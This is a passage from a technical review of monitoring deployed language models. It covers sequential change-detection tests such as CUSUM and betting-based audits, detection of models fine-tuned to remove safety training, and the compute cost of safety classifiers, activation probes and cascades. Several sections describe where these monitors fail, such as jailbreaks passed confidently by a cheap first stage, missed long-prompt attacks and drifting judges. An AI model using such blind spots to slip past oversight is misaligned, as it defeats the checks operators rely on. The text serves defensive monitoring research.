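The classical solution is CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It adds up small deviations from day to day. Let x_t be the flag rate on day t, expressed in standard deviations above its normal level. Starting from C₀ = 0, the operator computes

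C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + x_t − K)

and raises an alarm when C_t reaches a threshold H. The constant K is an allowance for ordinary variation. On an average day the sum falls by K, and the maximum stops it from going below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't delay a later alarm.

Suppose K is 0.5, H is 4, and the values for six days are 0.2, 1.7, 1.1, −0.3, 2.4 and 1.9. The sums for those days are 0, 1.2, 1.8, 1.0, 2.9 and 4.3, so the alarm comes on the sixth day, when the sum first exceeds H. A higher H produces fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The table shows this trade-off for K = 0.5, assuming the daily values are independent and normally distributed.

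| Threshold H | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay in detecting a rise of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 days | 6 days |
| 4 | 336 days | 8 days |
| 5 | 930 days | 10 days |

The average time to a false alarm is called the average run length. Each step in the table nearly triples it and delays detection by only two more days. A test that evaluated each day separately and had an average run length of 336 days would take about 25 days to detect the same rise.

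If the operator knows the distribution of scores both before and after the change, no method does better. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give this version of CUSUM, in which p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of the new score before and after the change:

M_t = p₁(x_t)/p₀(x_t) · max(M_{t−1}, 1)

The likelihood-ratio CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of all methods with the same average run length. For a rise of one standard deviation in normal data, the log-likelihood ratio is x_t − 0.5, which gives the first recursion with K = 0.5.

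In practice, an operator rarely knows what a future fault will look like, and toxicity scores aren't normally distributed. One option is to set the threshold by simulation. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a system for LLMs that choose between fixed options, simulated streams without a shift and chose thresholds that at most 5% of them crossed. This requires enough data from before the change, and it controls false alarms only for streams of the simulated length. Li calibrated the Page–Hinkley detector, a close relative of CUSUM, on separate data. It kept false alarms within the limit, but when a real change made a judge slightly more lenient, it detected the change only 8% of the time.

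### Testing by betting

Another approach is to bet on whether the models differ, which doesn't require the operator to know either distribution or fix the number of tests. The operator starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets that the models differ before seeing each new pair of scores, one from the old model and one from the new. If the models are the same, the game is fair and no strategy can raise the average wealth above 1, so growing wealth is evidence of a change.

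Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939, turns this into a test. If the null hypothesis is true and W_t is the wealth after t bets, then

P(W_t ≥ 1/α for any t) ≤ α

At the 5% level, 1/α is 20. The inequality holds for the same reason that a gambler who starts a fair game with £1 and plans to leave at £20 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of getting there. If the chance were higher, the gambler's average wealth would exceed £1, which is impossible in a fair game.

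The operator can monitor continuously because the guarantee holds "for any t". The chance of a false alarm is at most 5% across all checks combined, however many there are, so the operator can check the wealth after every prompt, stop as soon as it reaches 20, or continue if it falls just short. An ordinary p-value gives this protection for only one check, at a sample size chosen in advance.

Detection is faster when the natural logarithm of the wealth grows faster. A 5% test stops when the wealth reaches 20, whose logarithm is about 3, so if log wealth grows by 0.01 per prompt, the test stops after about 300 prompts. At the same rate, a 1% test stops after about 460 prompts, when the wealth reaches 100, whose logarithm is about 4.6.

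### The behavioural shift audit

The audit that Richter and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025 applies this method to language models. It compares a baseline model M, for example a certified version, with the current model M′. Let P and P′ be the distributions of their behaviour scores. For a tolerance ε, the hypotheses are

H₀: D(P, P′) ≤ ε  and  H₁: D(P, P′) > ε

The distance D depends on a small neural network φ, which assigns a number to each behaviour score. The audit repeats four steps:

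1. Send the next prompt to both models and score their outputs, giving b for the baseline and b′ for the current model.
2. Compute the betting score S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε) and multiply the wealth by it.
3. If the wealth has reached 1/α, stop and report a change.
4. Otherwise, train φ on all the pairs so far and return to step 1.

Training maximizes the average of log(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)), so φ learns to give higher numbers to scores typical of the baseline. If ε is 0, φ(b) is 0.1 and φ(b′) is −0.2, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.3. If the two scores had come from the opposite models, the factor would have been 0.7. If the model hasn't changed, both cases are equally likely, so the average factor is 1. This works only because φ is trained on each pair after the bet on it, since a network already trained on the pair could always make the wealth grow.

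The values of φ must stay within a limit smaller than ½ in either direction, so the betting score is always positive and one bad bet can't bankrupt the bettor. The neural-net distance is the largest average difference that any allowed φ can achieve:

D(P, P′) = max over φ of ( E[φ(b)] − E[φ(b′)] )

If this distance is at most ε, the average betting score is at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which never exceeds 1. Dividing by exp(ε) therefore ensures that the bettor does not profit on average when the models differ by no more than the tolerance.

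### Detecting models that had lost their safety training

Richter and colleagues tested the audit on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned each model on 50,000 unsafe answers to remove its safety training, and saved ten checkpoints during the fine-tuning. The models then continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection, and Google's Perspective API scored the continuations for toxicity. Each test could use up to 2,000 prompts, with ε set to 0 and a 5% false alarm limit.

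The audit detected the change in almost 80% of runs even for the checkpoints closest to the original model, and it needed fewer prompts for checkpoints further from it. To measure false alarms, the researchers compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds and up to 4,000 prompts. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%. This is consistent with the mathematical guarantee, but 24 repeats are too few to test it closely, since a single false alarm makes the rate 4.2%.

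They also compared the audit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test repeated after every 25 prompts. The repeated test raised false alarms in 8.3% of runs for Llama 3 and Gemma and in none for Mistral. The audit raised them in 4.2% of runs for Llama 3 and in none for Gemma or Mistral. The totals differ by three runs. Both samples were responses to the same prompts, which may have made them more alike than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes and its false alarms unusually rare. Li's 75% better illustrates the risk of repeated testing.

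The audit tolerates some evaluator error. Random noise in the toxicity scores slowed detection, but detection rates eventually reached the same level. A consistent bias, such as scores that are always 10% too low, shouldn't matter much because φ can learn to compensate for it. The audit isn't designed to find backdoors, since a behaviour that almost never appears barely changes the distribution of scores.

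### Choosing the tolerance

A test with ε = 0 will eventually detect any difference that φ can learn, including a harmless one. Setting ε above zero prevents this but slows the test, because dividing by exp(ε) reduces log wealth by ε at every prompt. If log wealth would otherwise grow by 0.01 per prompt, setting ε to 0.0038 reduces the growth to 0.0062, and the test takes about 480 prompts instead of 300.

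The most practical way to choose ε is to measure the distance produced by a change the operator would accept. Richter and colleagues got 0.0038 by comparing Llama 3 with itself under different sampling settings, including temperature. The distance between Llama 3 and a version tuned to refuse less often was 0.076, so a tolerance of roughly that size would let a serious change through.

They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity. All five versions became more toxic on average. The worst, whose training tasks included describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than the version tuned to refuse less. When the tolerance ε was low, the audit flagged all five in every run. The detection rate fell as ε approached each version's distance from the original.

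A second experiment tested translation into and from English, using BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The researchers set ε to 0.0072, the distance between Llama 3 8B with a plain prompt and the same model with worked examples added. The examples raised its average BLEU only from 0.168 to 0.177. The multilingual model Aya-23-8B scored 0.297, and the audit distinguished it from Llama 3 in nearly all runs after 100 prompts.

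With larger models, the same method gave a much looser tolerance. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the BLEU of Llama 3 70B from 0.079 to 0.121, so the method set ε at 0.0604. The audit then found no significant difference between Llama without the examples and Aya-23-35B in up to 600 prompts, although Aya's average score was 55% higher. The test had worked as specified, but an operator who cared about translation quality would have wanted an alarm. Before adopting a tolerance, an operator should check how large a change in the original score it allows.

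The estimated distance also depends on the amount of training data. For some checkpoints, it was still rising after the researchers had used the whole prompt collection. They therefore recommend estimating ε with about as many prompts as the test will use, and they average the distance found after the first batch with the one found near the end.

### When the model changes partway through

The audit assumes that M′ either differs from the baseline throughout or never does. In deployment, a model may behave normally for weeks before a fault appears, and losing bets can shrink the wealth in the meantime. If the wealth has fallen from 1 to 0.01, it must grow 2,000-fold to reach 20. At a growth rate of 0.01 per prompt, that takes about 760 prompts, compared with 300 from a wealth of 1.

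An e-detector solves this by starting a new bet with one more unit of wealth at every observation. If S_t is the betting score at time t, the total wealth is

M_t = (1 + M_{t−1}) · S_t,  with M₀ = 0

A bet that starts just after the change has no earlier losses to recover, but the guarantee is weaker in return. With an alarm threshold of 1/α, the average run length is at least 1/α, but a false alarm will eventually come. Shin and colleagues prove that this holds without independent or identically distributed data, as long as each bet is fair given everything that came before. The operator stakes one unit per observation, and fair bets return no more than the amount staked on average, so reaching a total of 1,000 takes at least 1,000 observations on average.

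The run length is counted in observations, so at 10,000 scored outputs a day, a threshold of 1,000 could mean ten false alarms daily. To expect at most one a year, the operator needs a threshold of 3.65 million. Raising the threshold this far adds little delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the threshold, which is only 15.1. At a growth rate of 0.01, the alarm would come about 1,500 outputs after the change, or in less than four hours.

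The best bet depends on the size of the change, which the operator doesn't know in advance. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review, describes averaging several e-detectors designed for different changes. The average is still an e-detector, so the same threshold applies.

### Learning what to look for in a single stream

The behavioural shift audit requires both models to answer the same prompts and the operator to choose a behaviour to score. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, October 2026 preprint) presents a method without either requirement. The method monitors one stream of texts or images and learns from earlier observations how the stream may have changed.

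A small calibration set of m outputs from before the change replaces the second model. For each new output X_t, the bettor chooses a function f_t using only earlier outputs in the stream, and the wealth is

M_t = (1 + M_{t−1}) · (1 + λ[f_t(X_t) − average of f_t over the calibration set])

The researchers set λ, the size of the bet, to 0.5. To choose f_t, the bettor estimates when a change may have happened and trains a classifier to distinguish outputs before that point from those after it. The classifier can use either embeddings or yes-or-no questions, which an LLM proposes after looking for topics whose frequency has changed. Another version averages the wealth of the embedding-based and question-based detectors.

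In a test with restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The bettor with LLM questions detected the change fastest, because it quickly settled on the question of whether a review mentioned the atmosphere. A fixed monitor that used embeddings of two descriptions of the true change was surprisingly slow, which is more evidence that anchor texts are hard to write, even for someone who knows what to look for. On bird photographs, where yellow bills or white crowns became more common, averaging the two detectors worked best.

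The most realistic test used clinical notes that an AI scribe drafted at the University of California, San Francisco, in the 60 days before and after a vendor updated its model in February 2026. The embedding detector and the average detected the change fastest, probably because the update changed the overall structure of the notes. The LLM questions were slower but more informative. In one stream, the share of notes from which clinicians cut unnecessary content fell from 91% to 68%, which suggests that the drafts had improved.

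The adaptive monitors were faster than the fixed ones on the reviews and notes, at the same nominal run length. But the researchers built the streams by sampling from pools of earlier and later examples, so the streams had no gradual trends or weekly cycles. They also measured false alarms only for the detectors without an LLM, and argue that the result carries over to those with one.

The formal guarantee holds only as m grows without limit. In simulations, 30 calibration outputs kept the average run length near or above its target. The largest target tested was 10,000 outputs, which is one day of traffic in the earlier example. An operator who wants at most one false alarm a year would probably need a larger calibration set, because even a small error in its average affects every bet.

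### What live traffic does to the assumptions

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, places all these methods in one framework, published in June. Each interaction consists of a prompt, a response and any feedback from the user or a tool. The operator reduces it to a score Z_t, computes a statistic W_t from the scores so far, and raises an alarm at

τ = the first t at which W_t(Z₁, …, Z_t) > b

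CUSUM and betting are different choices of W_t. Xie mainly argues, without experiments, that interactions depend on each other. Users adapt to earlier answers, retrieved documents change, and tools create feedback loops.

This dependence can break a betting test. Suppose a bet multiplies the wealth by 1.3 or 0.7 with equal probability, so the game is fair. If ten outputs in one conversation all have the same result, the wealth changes by a factor of 1.3¹⁰ = 13.8 or 0.7¹⁰ = 0.03. The average factor is then 6.9 instead of 1, so Ville's inequality no longer applies. As with the permutation test, the operator can avoid this by using one output per conversation or placing a single bet on the conversation's average score.

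Changing prompts are less of a problem when two models answer the same ones. If the models are identical, each is equally likely to produce the higher score, whatever the prompt. The exact audit with ε = 0 should therefore stay valid even if the prompt mix changes every day. A positive tolerance weakens this protection, because the models may differ more on sensitive prompts, and a rise in such prompts can push the distance above ε. A single-stream monitor lacks this protection, so it will raise an alarm when users change their questions, and the operator then has to work out whether the prompts or the model caused it.

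A continuous test also makes a perfectly stable baseline more important. If weekend outputs differ so slightly from the calibration set that log wealth grows by only 0.0001 per output, a 5% betting test will still raise an alarm after about 30,000 outputs. It is therefore better to test whether a rate has exceeded an acceptable limit than whether it has changed at all. Li, for example, tests whether an average quality score has fallen more than 0.05 below its healthy level. After a deliberate update, the old baseline no longer applies, and Xie suggests the operator may have to suspend guarantees based on it and rebuild them.

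The evaluator may change too. Zhou and colleagues warn that their guarantee fails if the LLM answering the yes-or-no questions drifts. Li checks for this by regularly giving the judge a fixed set of outputs with human labels and running a second betting test on the gap between its scores and the labels. A change in the product can't affect these fixed outputs, so an alarm from the second test suggests that the judge has changed. If both tests raise alarms close together, the system attributes them to the judge, because a changed judge makes the first alarm unreliable.

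When Li replaced the judge Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the system correctly reported a changed judge in all 60 runs. With a stricter judging prompt, it was correct in 110 of 120 runs. The rule works only if the fixed outputs reveal a change in the judge before, or soon after, live traffic triggers the main alarm, so the operator has to rescore them often enough. It could also miss a real product fault that coincides with a change in the judge.

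Finally, operators usually monitor more than one number. Suppose a fault affects one of 20 equally common topics, and log wealth for that topic grows by 0.01 per output. With a separate test for each topic and a Bonferroni correction, the affected topic's test must reach a wealth of 20/0.05 = 400, which takes about 600 outputs on that topic, or 12,000 in total. In a pooled test, the change in the average is only a twentieth as large. Growth is roughly proportional to the square of the change, so the pooled test would need about 120,000 outputs. In an experiment by Li, separate tests detected a mild fault in one topic that the pooled test never detected.

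Different faults also need different signals. In tests by Saeed and colleagues, detectors based on confidence scores or embeddings missed changes in how often each answer was the correct one. A simple comparison of how often the model chose each answer, over windows of 50 decisions, detected 95% to 99% of these changes.

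## How much computation the evaluators add

Continuous monitoring needs a steady supply of scored outputs, and every score takes computation. The overhead is the evaluator's cost as a fraction of what serving the model costs:

overhead = s × (R·c_R + W·c_W) / (N·p_N + M·p_M)

The operator scores a share s of the outputs. For each scored output, the evaluator reads R tokens and writes W, at costs of c_R and c_W per token. The deployed model reads N tokens and writes M, at costs of p_N and p_M per token. Writing a token usually costs more than reading one.

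### The accounting behind one published figure

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a system for blocking information about chemical weapons adds 23.7% to the computation. One classifier checks the prompt and another checks the answer as the model generates it. Anthropic fine-tuned both from Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model.

In 1,000 random exchanges from Claude.ai, the average input was 19,323 tokens long and the average answer was 607. The input classifier processes the input and generates a single token, while the output classifier processes the answer without generating any, because an extra layer turns its internal vectors directly into a score.

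The paper bases its costs on Anthropic's API prices but doesn't list those prices. At the time, the large model cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, and the small one cost $0.80 and $4. At those prices, serving an average exchange costs 6.7 cents and classifying it costs 1.6 cents. The overhead is therefore 23.8%, which almost exactly matches the published figure.

Nearly all of the 23.7% overhead comes from reading prompts. A classifier that reads only the answers would add 0.7%, but it couldn't apply any rule that depends on the question. The overhead also depends on the lengths of prompts and answers. For a prompt of 200 tokens and an answer of 600, it falls to 6.7%, because output tokens, which cost more than input tokens, then make up most of the serving cost. An operator should therefore put its own token counts into the formula instead of using the 23.7% figure.

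The large model can also be prompted to act as its own classifier, without special training. When Sharma and colleagues tried this and let the model reason first, it wrote about 480 tokens of reasoning per exchange. At the prices above, that reasoning would cost as much as serving the exchange.

### The instruments in order of cost

Prices include profit margins and discounts, so it helps to count operations too. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to compare a small guard model with an activation probe, which is a small classifier that reads the deployed model's internal activations. The table extends the comparison to the other instruments, assuming that each reads a whole 800-token exchange and that the deployed model has 27 billion parameters.

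| Instrument | Example | Operations per token | Share of serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | Linear probe on all layers | 0.4 million | 0.0007% |
| Embedding model | EmbeddingGemma 2, 0.27 billion parameters | 0.5 billion | 1.0% |
| Small encoder with a classification head | GLiGuard, 0.3 billion | 0.6 billion | 1.1% |
| Guard model | Any with 8 billion | 16 billion | 30% |
| Reasoning classifier | 8 billion, writing 285 tokens | 16 billion | 40% |

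The order of the evaluators depends on the sizes of their models. The largest Harrier embedding model has 27 billion parameters, so it needs more than three times as many operations per token as the 8-billion-parameter guard model. A frontier model probably has far more than 27 billion parameters, which would make every share in the last column smaller.

### Delay is a separate cost

Scoring outputs after delivery adds computation but no delay. OpenAI runs its internal Safety Reasoner this way in some cases, so users get their answers quickly and the company can still intervene if it finds unsafe content. An inline classifier, which scores an answer while the model generates it, delays the user only if it falls behind the model. The system also has to act promptly when the classifier flags an answer. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, a programming error let participants receive up to 128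 more tokens after a flag.

A guard model that waits for the finished answer always adds some delay. In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) timed several of these models on safety benchmarks, in batches of eight inputs. The table also gives their F1 scores on responses.

| Guard model | Tokens written | Time per input | F1 on responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 3 | 29 ms | 65.1 |
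| REALGUARD, 8 billion | 15 | 57 ms | 81.6 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 3 | 62 ms | 64.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8 billion, strict | 12 | 64 ms | 81.3 |
| GuardReasoner, 8 billion | 285 | 792 ms | 81.0 |

GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before it gives a label. In the earlier example of an 800-token exchange, this reasoning adds about a third to the operations, but in these tests GuardReasoner took 27 times as long as Llama Guard 3. Time increases more than operations because the model generates its reasoning one token at a time. Despite the extra time, GuardReasoner did no better than Qwen3Guard on responses.

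REALGUARD is designed to keep the benefit of reasoning without generating the reasoning as text. It feeds its last internal vector back in as the next input, 1.6 times on average, and then gives its labels. A separate small model can write an explanation on request, which takes another 245 ms. Liu and colleagues also trained a version that skips the feedback step, and its average F1 over prompts, refusals and responses was two points lower. That version took 68 ms, longer than REALGUARD even though it does less work, so differences of ten milliseconds in these timings probably mean little.

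If an answer takes 12 seconds to write, few users would notice an extra 64 ms at the end, but 792 ms would lengthen the wait by about 7%. These are times per input, and a user might wait longer if the whole batch takes longer. Liu and colleagues don't name the hardware they used for the timings.

### How an activation probe works

An activation probe is so cheap because the deployed model has already done most of the work. As the model processes each token, every layer produces a vector of activations. The probe joins the vectors from all layers into one long vector h_t and computes

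z_t = w · h_t + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and a higher z_t means a higher probability of harm. This is the same logistic regression that works on embeddings, but it computes a new score for every token.

One odd word can produce a high score by chance, so Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens during training and use a running average in deployment. With a window of four, for example, scores of −3, 5, −3 and −3 average −1 and raise no flag, while scores of 2, 3, 2 and 3 average 2.5 and may well raise one.

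Each training label describes a whole exchange, but a harmful answer may begin harmlessly, so an ordinary loss would penalize the probe for correctly scoring the beginning as safe. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each position t by exp(z̄_t), where z̄_t is the averaged score, and divide by the sum of these weights. If three positions have averages of −3, −2 and 3, the third gets 99% of the weight. Training then concentrates on the passage the probe scores as most harmful, which in a harmless exchange is its worst false alarm.

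A probe for Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well as a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 when both had the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations. The test used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get forbidden information about weapons. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, however. The two also tended to make different mistakes, so a weighted average of their scores worked better than either alone.

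Probes have more difficulty with long texts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged over the whole text missed nearly all such requests inside very long prompts, because the harmless tokens outweighed the harmful ones. A probe that used the highest running average caught most of them but flagged 14% of long harmless prompts. The researchers chose a design that computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. It caught nearly all the long attacks and flagged only 1.2% of the long harmless prompts. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked but took 22 times as much computation.

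Most commercial APIs don't provide the activations a probe needs. A probe is also specific to the model it was trained on. If a new version represents the same text differently, the probe's flag rate may change even though the outputs haven't. To compare two versions, an operator should use an evaluator that takes only text as input.

### What a cascade saves and what it loses

In a cascade, a cheap evaluator scores every output and passes only the suspicious ones to an expensive evaluator. If the cheap stage costs c₁ and passes on a share e of the traffic to a stage that costs c₂, then

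overhead = c₁ + e · c₂

If a first-stage evaluator uses 0.2% as much computation as serving and passes 5% of outputs to a second stage that uses 20%, the two stages together add 0.2% + 5% × 20% = 1.2%. Running the second stage on every output would add 20% by itself. This assumes that the escalated outputs have average length. If they are twice as long, the two-stage total is 2.2%.

The second stage can't detect violations that the first stage doesn't escalate. Suppose a million outputs contain 100 violations, the first stage escalates 95 of them, and the second stage detects 90% of those. The cascade then finds about 86. If an operator instead used the same 1.2% of added computation to run the second-stage evaluator on random outputs, it could score 6% of the traffic and would find about five violations.

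The first stage can tolerate many false positives because it only escalates outputs and doesn't block them. In the example, it escalates 49,905 acceptable outputs along with the 95 violations. Operators should therefore set its threshold low and accept a higher e to miss fewer violations.

### From 23.7% to about 1%

Cunningham and colleagues describe three steps by which Anthropic reduced the computation its classifiers use. The table gives the computation at each step relative to the previous generation, which combined an input classifier with an output classifier. The last column is this figure multiplied by the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues reported.

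| System | Relative computation | Real queries refused | Rough share of serving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% | 23.7% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.038% | 36% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 6.6% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.8% |

The shares in the last column are approximate. The previous generation in this comparison used a smaller output classifier than the 2025 system, and the systems guarded different Claude models.

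Reading the prompt and answer together takes more computation but catches answers whose meaning is clear only from the prompt. The two-stage cascade then reduced computation by a factor of 5.4. Better software and an updated classifier accounted for a factor of 3, so the cascade contributed a factor of less than 2. Its first stage was a language model about a third the size of the second, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. The first stage accounted for 77% of the total computation (0.33 out of 0.33 + 0.10), so a second stage that used less computation could have saved little more.

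Replacing the first stage with a probe removed most of that cost. The final system escalates an exchange when the probe's score exceeds a threshold, and then combines both scores:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −4, the result is −0.7, so the classifier's score can outweigh the probe's. Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and the probe escalated about 5.5% of it. Participants in human testing found one serious weakness, a lower rate than for any of the earlier systems.

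A cascade of this kind can save less computation in deployment than in tests. On the researchers' test exchanges, it outperformed the separate classifier alone with a hundredth of the computation. On live traffic, a 5.5% escalation rate would reduce the classifier's computation by a factor of about 18.

### Why the other figures aren't comparable

Kramár and colleagues use the probe's classification when its score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and send the prompts in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. They report separately that a cascade of this kind did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Running Flash on 8% of average-length prompts would cost about a twelfth as much as running it on all of them, so either the two figures describe different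 settings or the deferred prompts were unusually short.

Both results come from test sets of prompts, not from live traffic or from the model's outputs. They also depend on the researchers' decision to count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, which suits a large public product but not every operator. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini, but the paper does not report the overhead of that deployment.

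OpenAI reported in October 2025 that safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. If "total" includes the safety reasoning, it added as much as 19% to the compute used for everything else (0.16/0.84). OpenAI typically starts a launch with strict policies and a lot of checking, then adjusts both as it learns about the risks, so the typical share is lower than 16%.

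The four headline numbers therefore measure different things:

| System | Figure | Relative to |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | 23.7% | The price of serving the model |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 3.5% | The previous generation of classifiers |
| Gemini probe with Flash | About 2% | Running Flash on every test prompt |
| OpenAI's safety reasoning | Up to 16% | Total compute in some launches |

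To compare the figures for added computation, an operator first has to convert them to a share of serving cost, and only the Anthropic papers give enough information to attempt this.

### Classifiers without a GPU

Guard models usually run on GPUs, the expensive processors that also run language models. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether classifiers that run on ordinary processors (CPUs) could replace guard models for recognising jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. The CPU classifiers count words and short sequences of characters, and give more weight to those that are rare in other texts. The last column shows the share of jailbreaks each classifier caught in five collections it hadn't seen in training.

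| Classifier | Processor | Time | Cost per million prompts | F1, familiar collections | Unfamiliar jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | CPU | 3.4 ms | $0.17 | 0.964 | 27% |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | CPU | 49.4 ms | $2.77 | 0.968 | 26% |
| Mamba, 130 million parameters | GPU | 24.3 ms | $6.80 | 0.960 | 97.5% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | GPU | 48.5 ms | $13.54 | 0.974 | 66.5% |

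On familiar material, the cheapest classifier scored within one point of the most expensive and cost an eightieth as much. The estimates probably overstate the cost gap because they assume each machine handles one prompt at a time. LightGBM is no faster than Gemma, and it costs less only because a CPU server costs a fifth as much per hour. If the GPU could process five prompts in the time it takes to process one, LightGBM would no longer be cheaper.

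The CPU classifiers failed on unfamiliar material because they give almost no weight to words they didn't see in training. Mamba looks much better, but 97% of the prompts in this test were jailbreaks. Mamba's precision and recall imply that it also flagged about 40 of the 100 harmless prompts.

Majhi and colleagues then built a cascade that escalates a prompt to Mamba if LightGBM's score is between 0.35 and 0.65. LightGBM passed 72% of the unfamiliar jailbreaks with high confidence, so they never reached Mamba. The cascade's F1 on this set was 0.573, compared with 0.981 for Mamba alone. Even on familiar material, putting a list of fixed text patterns at the front of the cascade lowered F1 from 0.968 to 0.909. Adding a stage that uses little compute can therefore make a system worse, and escalating only uncertain cases does not catch errors the first evaluator makes with high confidence.

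The safeguard is to send a few randomly chosen outputs to the second stage regardless of their score. In the earlier example, sending 0.1% of the outputs that the first stage cleared would add 0.02% to the overhead. When violations are rare, it works better to sample more heavily from outputs just below the threshold.

All these results concern prompts. Word counts might do better on a deployed model's outputs, whose style is more uniform, but they would probably fail in the same way when the model starts producing a new kind of harmful text.

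### Embeddings or language models

A small embedding model needs about a thirtieth of the operations of an 8-billion-parameter guard model. Its larger advantage is that the operator can store the embeddings and reuse them. Comparing a stored embedding of 768 numbers with a new anchor or centroid takes about 1,500 operations, while a guard model has to process the whole text again for each new policy. Clustering loses some of this advantage if an LLM first summarises every conversation, a step that made up most of the cost of Anthropic's Clio.

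Saving computation with an embedding model is worthless if the embeddings don't capture the change the operator needs to detect. The drift guard in Frias's audit used little computation but missed all 56 changed instructions. A larger embedding model wouldn't necessarily help. The 27-billion-parameter Harrier needs roughly 45 times the computation of the 0.6-billion-parameter version and scores about five points higher on the multilingual leaderboard, which doesn't test for reversed advice. A small embedding model run on all traffic is a good choice for detecting changes of topic. For negations, doses and permissions, the operator should use a model that reads the text, even if the budget covers only some of the traffic.

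### The cost of comparing with a reference

The computation needed for kernel tests such as maximum mean discrepancy grows with the square of the sample size, but 10,000 outputs on each side make only about 200 million pairs. Comparing those pairs takes roughly 300 billion operations if each embedding has 768 numbers. EmbeddingGemma 2 needs about as many operations to embed a single 600-token answer, so at this sample size the comparison adds almost nothing to the computation needed to embed the outputs.

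With a million outputs on each side, there are two trillion pairs, and a full table of their similarities would fill 16 terabytes. A permutation test uses those similarities again for each shuffle, so the operator has to store or recompute them. Running the test on a random sample of 10,000 outputs from each side is simpler.

Producing the reference can take more computation than either step. An audit that sends each prompt to an older model as well as the current one has to generate a second full response. For 2,000 prompts a day in a service that produces a million outputs a day, this adds about 0.2% to the service's computation, plus the resources needed to keep the old model available.

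### Scoring only a sample

Overhead falls in proportion to the share of outputs scored, but the wait for rare events grows by the same factor. If a service produces n outputs a day, a share π of them violates the policy, and the evaluator recognises a share r of violations, then the average wait for the first detection is

1 / (s · n · π · r) days

The table assumes a million outputs a day and an evaluator that costs 20% of serving and recognises every violation.

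| Share scored | Overhead | Average wait, 1 violation in 10,000 | Average wait, 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 14 minutes | 1 day |
| 10% | 2% | 2.4 hours | 10 days |
| 1% | 0.2% | 1 day | 100 days |

These are average waits. An operator would have to wait three times as long for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation, so at 1% sampling the rarer kind could go unseen for most of a year.

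Sampling also makes changes in a known rate slower to confirm. Suppose violations double from 100 to 200 a day. An operator who scores every output sees a rise of ten standard errors on the first day. At 1% sampling, the expected count rises from one a day to two, and the difference takes about nine days to reach three standard errors.

Sampling is much less of a problem for measuring common behaviour. A 1% sample still contains 10,000 outputs a day, so if 20% of outputs are refusals, the standard error of the refusal rate is 0.4 percentage points. A 1% sample is therefore enough to track refusals, topics or average length, but not to catch a rare dangerous answer.

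Sampling also can't protect users from the outputs it skips, because an operator can block only what it scores. It makes sense to screen all traffic with a probe or another low-compute classifier, and to use most of the remaining compute on the outputs it flags. The operator can then run the most accurate evaluator on a small random sample of traffic to find what the first classifier misses.
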